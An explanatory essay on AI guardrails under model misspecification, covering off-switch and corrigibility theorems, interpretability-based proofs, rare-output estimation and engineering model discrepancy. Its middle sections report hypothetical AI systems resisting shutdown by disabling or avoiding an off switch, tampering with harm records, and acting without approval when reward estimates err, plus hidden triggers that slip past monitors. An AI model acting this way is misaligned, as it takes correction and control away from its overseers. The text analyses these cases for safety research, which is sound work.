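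For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts as its estimate. If α is below δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never too low for any action.

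This can make the guardrail extremely cautious. If the true theory has a prior of 1 percent and δ is 5 percent, α must be below 0.0005. Any theory with a posterior of at least 0.0005 then stays on the list, and its prediction alone can block an action.

Both theorems assume that the true theory has a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues note that if it doesn't, the convergence result for independent data can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the theories closest to it in KL divergence. But the bound on harm then limits only the harm those theories predict. Suppose the guardrail's theories are constant rates of harm of 0.1 percent, 0.2 percent and so on, and α is 0.0005. After a million bookings, only the 0.6 percent rate will be left on the list, so the guardrail will report 0.6 percent even for a booking with a 50 percent chance of harm. The paper's open problems include finding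 bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, which might remove the need for one completely correct theory.

Their experiment tests how well the guardrail works when the hypotheses *do* include the truth. An agent chooses up to 25 times among ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden rule determines which features add to the average reward. All 1,024 possible rules are equally likely at the start. A reward above a certain threshold makes the machine explode, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety.

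Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended heavily on α. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent with α near 1, because it rarely rejected anything. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. Since each rule has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives a 95 percent guarantee only for α below about one in 20,000. With larger values, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires. But with large values it usually underestimated the risk of the actions it most needs to catch, those with a true risk of 50 percent.

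The choice of risk limit also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10 percent per action. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10 percent risk have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that can tamper with the records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If the agent corrupts the records, the second theory fits better, and the first, which is true, loses probability. A small enough α will probably keep both theories on the list until the first corruption. The guardrail can then block that first attempt, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

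### Hypotheses that leave things open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have developed since 2020, drops the requirement that a hypothesis give a probability to everything. A hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, which lets it describe one regularity precisely and leave the rest of the world open. The agent judges each way of acting by its worst expected result within the set. The true world may be far more complicated than anything the agent can compute, as long as one of the sets contains it.

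For the holiday assistant, one such hypothesis might be that bookings through the main providers go over the limit at most 0.2 percent of the time, while anything may happen with the other providers. This hypothesis is true in the example. An assistant relying on it would correctly book only through the main providers, even if it never learned the 50 percent figure.

The assistant has to tell the providers apart, though. If it can't, a set that contains the truth must allow a 50 percent risk for any booking, and the cautious choice is not to book. Infra-Bayesianism also still assumes a weaker form of realizability, in which one of the sets has to contain the truth.

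*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) proposes surrounding each of an ordinary Bayesian learner's hypotheses with a KL ball, like the one Watson and Holmes use, and taking the worst case within it. If the ball is large enough to reach the truth, the learner won't underestimate the risk in the long run. A ball around a rate of 0.6 percent would need a radius of 1.87 to include a booking with a 50 percent risk. An assistant that can't distinguish the providers would then have to treat every booking as that dangerous.

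### The off-switch theorem

In the arguments so far, uncertainty is a problem that a guardrail has to handle. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead presents it as a reason for an AI system to let people switch it off. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot wants to do what is best for the human. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides.

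Suppose the robot assigns 80 percent probability to *U* being 10 and 20 percent to *U* being −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 2 = 6. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when *U* is positive, so the expected value is 8, which is 2 higher.

The theorem generalises this. With a rational human, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

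Δ = min{ P(*U* > 0) · E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) · E[−*U* | *U* < 0] }.

This is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so such a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

If the human in the example makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 8 − 10*e*. Once *e* exceeds 20 percent, the robot does better by acting at once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends this kind of calculation to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. Sometimes a robot should not defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car should not be given an off switch.

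The robot also needs to believe that it could be wrong. If *U* is positive under all its hypotheses, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes acting immediately better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

### A sign error

Carey (2017) took up that question in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to serve goals that only the human knows. In Carey's game, a parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One path is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe alternative is worth 1. The AI system knows the formula and learns about θ from the human's instructions.

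In 10 percent of cases, however, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The first path then appears to be worth 2 or 54, both more than the safe alternative. Even if the robot learns θ perfectly from the human's instructions, this no longer affects its choice.

The error and θ = 1 coincide in 5 percent of games. Each of these games costs 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average can't exceed

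0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6,

whatever the human does.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. It treats an order to shut down as evidence about θ, and with the wrong formula, no value of θ makes shutting down look better than carrying on. This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, because the robot in the theorem judges its action by hypotheses that might include the truth, while this robot's hypotheses leave out the true formula.

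Carey next considers a robot hard-coded to shut down whenever it is told to. The human asks for the safe path and, if the robot takes the other one, orders it to shut down. The human gets 1 in the 90 percent of games without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. This design has the advantage of relying on one small piece of code instead of the whole prior and reward function.

But it works only if the robot can't avoid the button. If some route makes the button unavailable, the faulty robot takes it, and the result is −2.5 again. Carey tries two remedies. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a correctly programmed robot shut itself down, which achieves nothing. The second gives the robot the reward it would have received by carrying on. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit,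 for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

Testing the robot's beliefs first may not reveal the fault either. Under one proposal, the robot follows instructions for a trial period, then acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted those instructions accurately. But if the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the human always chooses the good one, the robot will predict every instruction correctly and repeatedly perform the bad action after the trial.

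Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so they aren't evidence of how common such errors are. The problem matters even if the errors are rare, because an off switch is mainly for situations in which something else has already gone wrong, and here the robot's willingness to switch off depends on the part that failed. A prior that covered every possible mistake would avoid the problem, but Carey considers reasoning over all possible worlds and values intractable.

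### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does not rely on uncertainty to make an AI system defer. The system gets a separate reward for deferring, with a larger weight than its reward for doing the task. In all, there are five separate terms, and their weights might be

*U* = 20*U*₁ + 12*U*₂ + 8*U*₃ + 4*U*₄ + *U*₅.

In a one-round game, *U*₁ is 1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. *U*₂ is negative if the assistant makes the off switch less likely to work. *U*₃ is 1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise. *U*₄ is negative if the assistant changes what can be achieved afterwards, for example by doing something irreversible. *U*₅ measures usefulness and lies between −*B* and *B*. Let *B* be 1, and let any impact subtract the full 4 points, which is the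 case *c*_min = −1 in Nayebi's notation.

An assistant that acts without waiting scores at most −20 + 8 + 1 = −11. One that waits scores at least 20 − 8 − 4 − 1 = 7, even if it does badly on everything else, so the margin is 18. The same comparison gives a margin of 10 for telling the truth and 2 for avoiding impact. An assistant that maximises *U* will therefore always wait, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects.

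These margins hold for any task reward between −1 and 1. If a programmer reverses the sign of *U*₅, the assistant may propose useless or harmful things, but it will still wait for approval. The design therefore tolerates Carey's sign error in the task reward, but not in *U*₁, where a reversed sign would teach the assistant never to wait.

In practice, developers would have to train a network to estimate these terms, so Nayebi also proves a bound for imperfect estimates. Let ε_model be the largest error in the estimated utility and ε_ctrl the amount by which the assistant's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Then

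P(failure) ≤ *C*(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where failure means acting or switching off without approval, lying, or having an impact, and *C* is the sum of the reciprocals of the margins. If the assistant fails to wait in a fraction *P* of cases, waiting instead would gain at least 18*P*. An assistant within ε_ctrl of the best can't be missing out on more than ε_ctrl, so *P* is at most ε_ctrl/18. Nayebi measures this shortfall by the true utility, which developers can't observe. If they measure it by the estimated utility, they have to add 2ε_model, which the bound more than covers.

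For the weights above,

*C* = 1/18 + 1/10 + 1/2 ≈ 0.66.

If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 0.66 × 0.05, or about 3.3 percent. Most of this comes from the narrow margin for impact. If a small impact could subtract only 2 points instead of 4, that margin would be zero and there would be no bound.

Halving both errors halves the bound, whereas in Carey's game one error changed the outcome completely. But ε_model is the maximum error over all possible histories, where a history includes the situation, what the assistant says and what it does. The bound can therefore be large even when the average error is small.

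Suppose the estimate is perfect except in one kind of history, which makes up one in a million test cases. In these histories, the assistant sends a peculiar message and then acts without approval, and the estimate is 50 points too high. The mean-squared error is 50²/1,000,000 = 0.0025. If a developer used that number for ε_model, with ε_ctrl still at 0.01, the bound would be 1.3 percent. But the true ε_model is 50, which puts the bound far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. An assistant that maximises the estimate and is free to send the message will always send it and then act without approval, because doing so can score −11 + 50 = 39 on the estimated utility, while waiting scores at most 29.

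Nayebi's multi-step theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in the learned rewards over all rounds and histories. The abstract describes the theorem as covering rewards "learned to mean-squared error ε", but neither the theorem's statement nor its proof connects this limit to mean-squared error. This matters for the paper's conclusion that what remains is ordinary machine learning, because ordinary training reduces average error on the available data and doesn't guarantee a limit on the largest error.

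The multi-step theorem also applies only to very short-sighted assistants. It requires every margin to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rounds and *M* is the largest possible reward in a round, here 45, so that later rewards can't outweigh an immediate safety gain. Since the smallest margin is 2, γ must be below about 0.022, which means a reward in the next round counts for at most about 2 percent of the same reward now. In an appendix, Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 for well-chosen weights when *c*_min is −1, but he considers raising one weight and ignores the increases that the others then need. The margin for impact is always smaller than the fourth weight, and *M* is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9 for any weights. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but doesn't work out how this would affect the margins.

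Even with a permitted γ, the bound weakens quickly, because round *t* (counting from zero) contributes a factor of 1/γᵗ. With the weights above and both errors at 0.01, adding a second round multiplies the bound by at least 46. The bound therefore rises from 3.3 percent for one round to more than 100 percent for two, which allows the assistant to fail every time.

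## Can a simplified account of a network's internals support a proof about it?

Nayebi's bound needs a limit on the largest error a trained network can make, which ordinary testing can't provide. Researchers might get such a limit through *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out from a network's learned weights what algorithm it carries out. The resulting explanation is an idealized model of the network, and the part of the computation that it fails to reproduce is the unmodeled remainder. Researchers who have the weights can study this remainder by running both the network and the explanation on any input and measuring the difference.

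### From an explanation to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language systems, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks got 99.92 percent right on average.

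All the networks solve the task in much the same way. A step called attention gives each of the four numbers a weight, which grows about 3.4-fold whenever the number goes up by one. If the input contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets about 77 percent of the weight. The network then raises each number's score as a possible answer in proportion to its weight, so the largest number usually gets the highest score. A direct path from the last number to the output has hardly any effect.

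Gross and colleagues turn this explanation into a proof as follows:

1. They use exact algebra to split the network's calculation into attention, copying and the direct path.
2. They keep the parts that the explanation covers and set the rest to whatever values would do the most damage.
3. They count the inputs that the network must still get right.

A general theorem shows that for any network of this design, the count is never too high, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but not make it false. The adequacy claim, that the explanation matches the network, is usually assumed, but this proof allows for any mismatch.

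Trying every input is also a proof, but a very long one, and each additional number in the input would make it at least 64 times longer. The explanation allows shorter proofs. Because attention takes a weighted average, it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs that correspond to a given input, it is right on that input too. Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time, and some also replace the attention weights with the rule that larger numbers get more attention.

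| Proof | Operations needed | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with attention and the direct path simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the simplification error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. But it cannot rule out failure on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, while the network actually fails on about 13,000. The last proof guarantees correct answers on only about 57 inputs.

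When proofs were the same length, they gave better bounds for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations found by other methods. This may turn out to be their main use, because an explanation that supports only a weak bound must have left out something the proof needed.

### How small errors add up

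The bounds get worse because a proof has to allow for the worst case of anything it doesn't track. Suppose one part of a network adds *k* to a score and another part subtracts *k*, where *k* can be anything from −10 to 10. The two always cancel, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately must allow for a total of −20. Gross and colleagues raised the bound in the third row of the table from 34.9 to 70.2 percent by using a trick that tracks this kind of shared dependence.

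Gross and colleagues could not find such a trick for every error. The part of the attention calculation that compares numbers is a product of several matrices (tables of weights). Its main pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", has a strength of about 7,800, and the next strongest has a strength of 13, so keeping only the main pattern of the product causes very little error. But when they simplified the individual matrices in this way and assumed that the small errors combined as badly as possible, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting proof guaranteed nothing.

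Suppose each value in a layer is a sum of 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by either 0.01 or −0.01. If every input is off by 1 and all the errors push the sum in the same direction, the sum is off by 100. If the errors are unrelated to the weights, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically off by about 1. After three such layers, the worst-case error is a million, while the typical error is still about 1.

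Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why errors don't build up through a network. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to fix the proofs. Their networks had a single attention layer and none of the MLP layers that contain a language system's neurons, so the problem appeared in about the easiest setting possible.

### Estimates in place of proofs

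The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed estimating errors instead of bounding the worst case. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu study *heuristic estimates*, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think they are related. In the three-layer example, such an estimate would put the error at about 1 instead of a million. Gross and colleagues suggest that this approach might avoid compounding errors.

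The estimate is no longer a guarantee, though, because its accuracy depends on how well the search finds connections between conditions inside the network. If a network does something harmful only when two internal conditions hold, and each holds for one input in 1,000, treating them as independent gives a risk of one in a million. But if the same trigger phrase causes both, the risk is one in 1,000.

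Wu and Hilton (2024) tested related methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often random inputs would make small transformers rank a particular unlikely word first. The true probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could use as much computation as 65,536 ordinary runs, usually too few to see the event even once. One group of methods, *importance sampling*, favours inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for that bias. Another group extrapolates from the network's internal activity. One of these methods splits the activity from each run into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them across runs, which turns *n* runs into *n*² artificial ones.

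Both groups did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best. This is a mixed result for heuristic estimates, because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that come close to producing the rare output, and a well-hidden trigger might not have any. The centre has since worked on using a network's weights to make estimates that are more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as a challenge for such methods. Even networks that small can be hard to explain.

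### What sparse autoencoders leave out

For a large language system, nobody has an explanation as complete as the one for finding the largest number. Researchers often start by simplifying the *activations*, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation **x** as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

**x** = *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + **e**.

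Each **d** is a *feature*, a direction that ideally stands for one recognisable concept, and each *a* is its strength. The *reconstruction error* **e** is whatever the features don't capture. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at just one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually made the model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate is an extrapolation and applies to the autoencoders of that time.

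The error is also partly systematic, and a larger dictionary would not gradually remove all of it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector, and over 90 percent of its length, from the original activation. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. This is worse for a safety argument than evenly spread noise, because a larger dictionary may reduce the average error while leaving the same contexts poorly explained.

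In Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work, researchers replaced parts of the network with interpretable features for a chosen prompt, kept the attention pattern fixed, and added an error term wherever the features' output differed from that of the parts they replaced. The combined account reproduces the network's output exactly, but only for that prompt. The error terms are measured but unexplained, and they change from prompt to prompt. A proof would need a bound on their size that holds for all prompts.

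Connections between features cause a similar difficulty. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports that features that never interact on the available data can still be joined by large weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections went unused across millions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Deleting them would give a simpler account that fits the data just as well. But if an unusual input activated two features joined by a deleted connection, the network would use that connection and the account would omit its effect.

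### Average fit and rare behaviour

Researchers often report the share of variance in the activations that an autoencoder explains. Suppose that one feature is active on one token in a million and makes the network approve a fraudulent payment. If activations are about the same size on that token as on others, leaving the feature out reduces the explained variance by roughly 0.0001 percentage points. An autoencoder that explains 99 percent of the variance could miss thousands of such features.

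Comparing outputs instead of activations doesn't solve this, because an average over outputs also gives rare events little weight. An example in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026), a paper on cheap ways of modifying networks, shows how bad the mismatch can be. The fully modified network always spreads its attention equally over three items. A simplified version of that modified network is exact in the common context but wrong in a rare one, which occurs with probability *p*. Its attention scores there are off by an amount proportional to

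*T* = √((1 − *p*)/*p*).

The KL divergence in the rare context is at most *T*, so the average over both contexts is at most *pT* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)). If *p* is one in a million, *T* is about 1,000 and the average is at most 0.001. But the simplified version can still put nearly all its attention on one item in the rare context. As that context gets rarer, the average divergence falls while the error in that context grows.

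### Are neurons easier to understand?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts when it has more concepts to represent than neurons.

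*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata's team at the company Goodfire ran preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". The team estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. It does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

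Other groups have reached compatible results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so it has a single job when judged by its output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions based on neurons can be as sparse as those from autoencoders.

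Describing a network by its neurons should help with proofs, because neurons are part of the network itself. A full list of their activations has no reconstruction error, so error appears only when someone drops some neurons or replaces them with descriptions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured both kinds of error in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, or "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations raised the system's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 percent. They also replaced individual neurons with simulations based on short written descriptions. When the neurons were strongly active, the simulations undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from switching them off.

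*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open systems. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger systems were cleaner in relative terms, with the share of neurons needed for each token falling from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest system has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which leaves more to explain.

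The largest Gemma system could therefore do without about a million neurons on a typical token with little loss in performance, which helps someone trying to understand its usual behaviour. A proof would still have to allow for the possibility that a million small contributions all push the same way, as in the compounding example, and that some of them aren't small on rare inputs. None of these studies gives a limit for such cases. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for reverse-engineering networks was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

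Two of the largest interpretability teams have meanwhile stopped making a full explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a network's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* turn an activation into ordinary sentences, whereas interpreting a sparse autoencoder's output takes a trained researcher. Such sentences can alert people to a problem while the system is running, but they don't establish a limit on what the network will do with other inputs.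 Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

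## How do engineers estimate errors in the form of a model?

Researchers who have a network's weights can compare the network with an explanation of it on as many inputs as they like. Engineers who model a reactor or a heart cell usually have only a few expensive experiments, and they know that their equations leave things out. They have developed ways to estimate how wrong such a model is and have learned where these methods fail.

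Most of this work builds on a 2001 framework by the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, who write each measurement *z* as

*z* = *f*(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*) + ε.

Here *x* stands for the conditions of the experiment, *f*(*x*, θ) is the model's output at its best parameter values θ, and ε is random measurement noise. The *discrepancy* δ(*x*) is the error that would remain even with the best θ and perfect instruments. Since nobody has a formula for it, Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it by a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. The usual version assumes the curve stays around zero and has similar values at neighbouring *x*. The engineer then estimates θ and δ together.

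Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, recommend adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after fitting form a smooth pattern, or when predictions get worse under new conditions. Sometimes the discrepancy is clearly real but small enough for practical use. In one example from *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014), a simulation of gas flowing through a bed of particles had an error of about 0.05 kilopascals, or 7 percent, on a pressure drop of 0.72 kilopascals.

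### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, use a toy example to show what goes wrong when people leave the discrepancy out. A machine turns effort *x* into work *y*. Without losses, *y* would be β*x*, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true β is 0.65. But friction takes a growing share, so the machine really delivers

0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*).

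At an effort of 4, that is 2.17 instead of 2.6. An engineer who doesn't know about the friction fits a straight line through the origin to noisy measurements. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the resulting estimates of β, with their standard deviations:

| Measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
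| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data make the engineer more certain of a wrong value, as they did for the holiday assistant that assumed every booking was equally risky. With 91 measurements at efforts from 2 to 6, the true efficiency is about 17 standard deviations from the estimate. In the first column, the estimate from 31 measurements happens to be close to 0.65, but further data move it away again.

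The columns also give different values of β. If the straight line were right, every range of efforts would eventually lead to the same β. An engineer who fits a model separately to different experiments and gets incompatible parameters has evidence of a structural error, even without knowing the true relationship.

Even with the true β, the straight line would mispredict the machine's output. At an effort of 6, the machine delivers 3.0, while a line with the fitted slope of 0.565 predicts 3.39 and a line with the true slope predicts 3.9. When a model is wrong, the physically correct parameter value may not be the one that predicts best.

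### Separating the slope from the friction

Adding a discrepancy term makes the engineer less overconfident. The estimate of β becomes much more uncertain and no longer gets worse with more data. But O'Hagan finds that the estimate still misses 0.65.

Every slope fits the data if the discrepancy is adjusted to match. If β is 0.65, the discrepancy has to be −0.12 at an effort of 2 and −0.43 at an effort of 4. If β is 0.5, it has to be 0.18 and 0.17 at those same efforts. Both combinations reproduce the machine exactly, so even unlimited data could not show which is right. Statisticians say that the parameter and the discrepancy are *confounded*. The choice depends on what the engineer assumed beforehand. Assuming that the discrepancy stays around zero favours slopes that run through the middle of the data, but real friction only takes work away.

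Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recover the true efficiency only when they make realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. For this machine, O'Hagan requires that the discrepancy curve be zero and level at zero effort, because there are no losses there, and that it slope downward at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, because friction grows. These requirements come from knowledge of how machines work, not from the measurements.

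Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, reduce the required knowledge to one number per parameter, the model's average error when the parameter has its true value. If nobody knows this average, they suggest zero as the default. For efforts from 0 to 4, the default would give an efficiency estimate of 0.575, hardly better than the straight line, because the true average is −0.15. They also suggest assuming a zero average only over conditions where the model is known to be more accurate. Doing this for efforts below 0.5, where there is little friction, would give 0.639 with unlimited data. That is much closer, but it still requires knowing where the model is most accurate.

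Larger models have the same problem. *Hyper-differential sensitivity analysis with respect to model discrepancy* (2026) deals with simulations that engineers can compare with a more accurate simulation only a few times. Infinitely many versions of the discrepancy between the two fit those comparisons exactly, so the choice among them depends on prior assumptions.

### Predicting what nobody has measured

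The engineer may only want to predict how much work the machine will do, not to learn β. With measurements at efforts between 0 and 4, the discrepancy term gives good predictions at an effort of 1.5, and they improve with more data even though β remains uncertain. These measurements provide little information about the discrepancy at an effort of 6, so taking more of them doesn't help there, and predictions get worse the further the effort is beyond the measured range.

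O'Hagan's second example shows how large such errors can be. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Its true temperature peaks at 12.2 after 2.2 units of time. Fitting a plausible but wrong formula to 91 measurements from the first unit of time, with no discrepancy term, puts the peak after 5 units, at 19.4 with a standard deviation of only 1.6.

Safety questions are often even harder because they concern a different kind of quantity from the one people can measure. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, explain why the usual discrepancy term fails here. Let *y* be something measurable, such as the position of a part, and *q* the quantity that matters, such as the load at which the part breaks. Each needs its own discrepancy term, δ_y and δ_q. Engineers can learn about δ_y from measurements of *y*, but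 they have no measurements of *q* from which to learn δ_q, and no general rule converts one discrepancy into the other.

Many engineering models combine a theory that nobody doubts, such as the conservation of energy, with rougher formulas for particular materials or parts. Oliver and colleagues' remedy is to leave the theory unchanged and add an error term to the rough formula, where the error arises. Both *y* and *q* depend on that formula, so engineers can use measurements of *y* to learn about the formula's error, then use the theory to work out how that error affects *q*.

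They illustrate this with a weight on a spring whose motion a damper slows down. Newton's second law gives

mass × acceleration = spring force + damper force.

The method has the most to work with in the version where the engineer trusts Newton's law and the formula for the spring but not the formula for the damper, which assumes a constant damping coefficient. The engineer has measured the positions of weights of mass 1 and 2 over time and wants to predict the top speed of a weight of mass 5. Oliver and colleagues let the damping coefficient vary randomly and use the measurements to estimate how much variation is needed. Unlike the engineer's uncertainty about β, this variation does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, because it represents an error in the formula rather than a lack of measurements.

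The engineer must also check that the damper will be working in conditions like those of the tests. Knowing why the formula is wrong helps with this. Suppose someone has noticed that the damper warms up, which probably thins the fluid inside it. The weights all start at rest with the spring stretched by the same amount, so the damper has to absorb the same energy each time, and a heavier weight moves more slowly. Even with the untested weight of 5, then, the damper should get no hotter and move no faster than it did in the tests. Similarly, engineers can predict how a new building will respond to a load if its steel never stretches further than steel has in the laboratory.

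However, the theory has to be right. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not detect an unknown effect that influences *q* but hardly affects the measurements of *y*.

An error term inside the model can also be too weak. Sire, Garnier and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration for Prediction in a Multi-Output Transposition Context*, study a simulation of a metal cylinder hitting a wall, which has three outputs, and treat only one as measurable. To represent the model's error, they let some inputs vary that engineers normally keep fixed. This can't work if varying those inputs changes the output by less than that error.

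### A heart model that passed its test

Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) show in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* how a conventional check can miss a dangerous error. They treated one published model of a human heart cell as reality, generated slightly noisy data from it, and fitted a second published model to that data. The two models contain the same electric currents, but five currents behave somewhat differently.

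Lei and colleagues adjusted eight parameters to fit five heartbeats at one beat per second, and the fit was excellent. They then tested the fitted model at two beats per second, a common check in this field, and the predictions were again very accurate. Finally, they simulated a drug that blocks 75 percent of a potassium current that helps the cell return to rest after each beat. In "reality", the drug made each beat somewhat longer, but the fitted model predicted that the cell would fail to return to rest at all. Predictions from 200 parameter sets, drawn from the range that the data supported, were too alike to tell apart by eye, so their spread did not reveal the large error.

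The faster heartbeat provided new data, but it did not test the part of the model that the drug prediction depended on. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest, 2023) describes a way to choose better tests. An engineer calculates how strongly the prediction responds to each of the model's parameters, then looks for an experiment whose measurements respond in the most similar way. An error that matters for the prediction should then show up in the experiment too. But the calculation relies on the model itself, so it can't account for an influence that the model leaves out.

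Lei and colleagues also tried several discrepancy terms on models of a single ion channel, a pore that lets current into or out of the cell. They fitted one model to data from another, under a voltage that rose and fell in waves, and then predicted the current under two other patterns of voltage. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in picoamperes for the first model they fitted:

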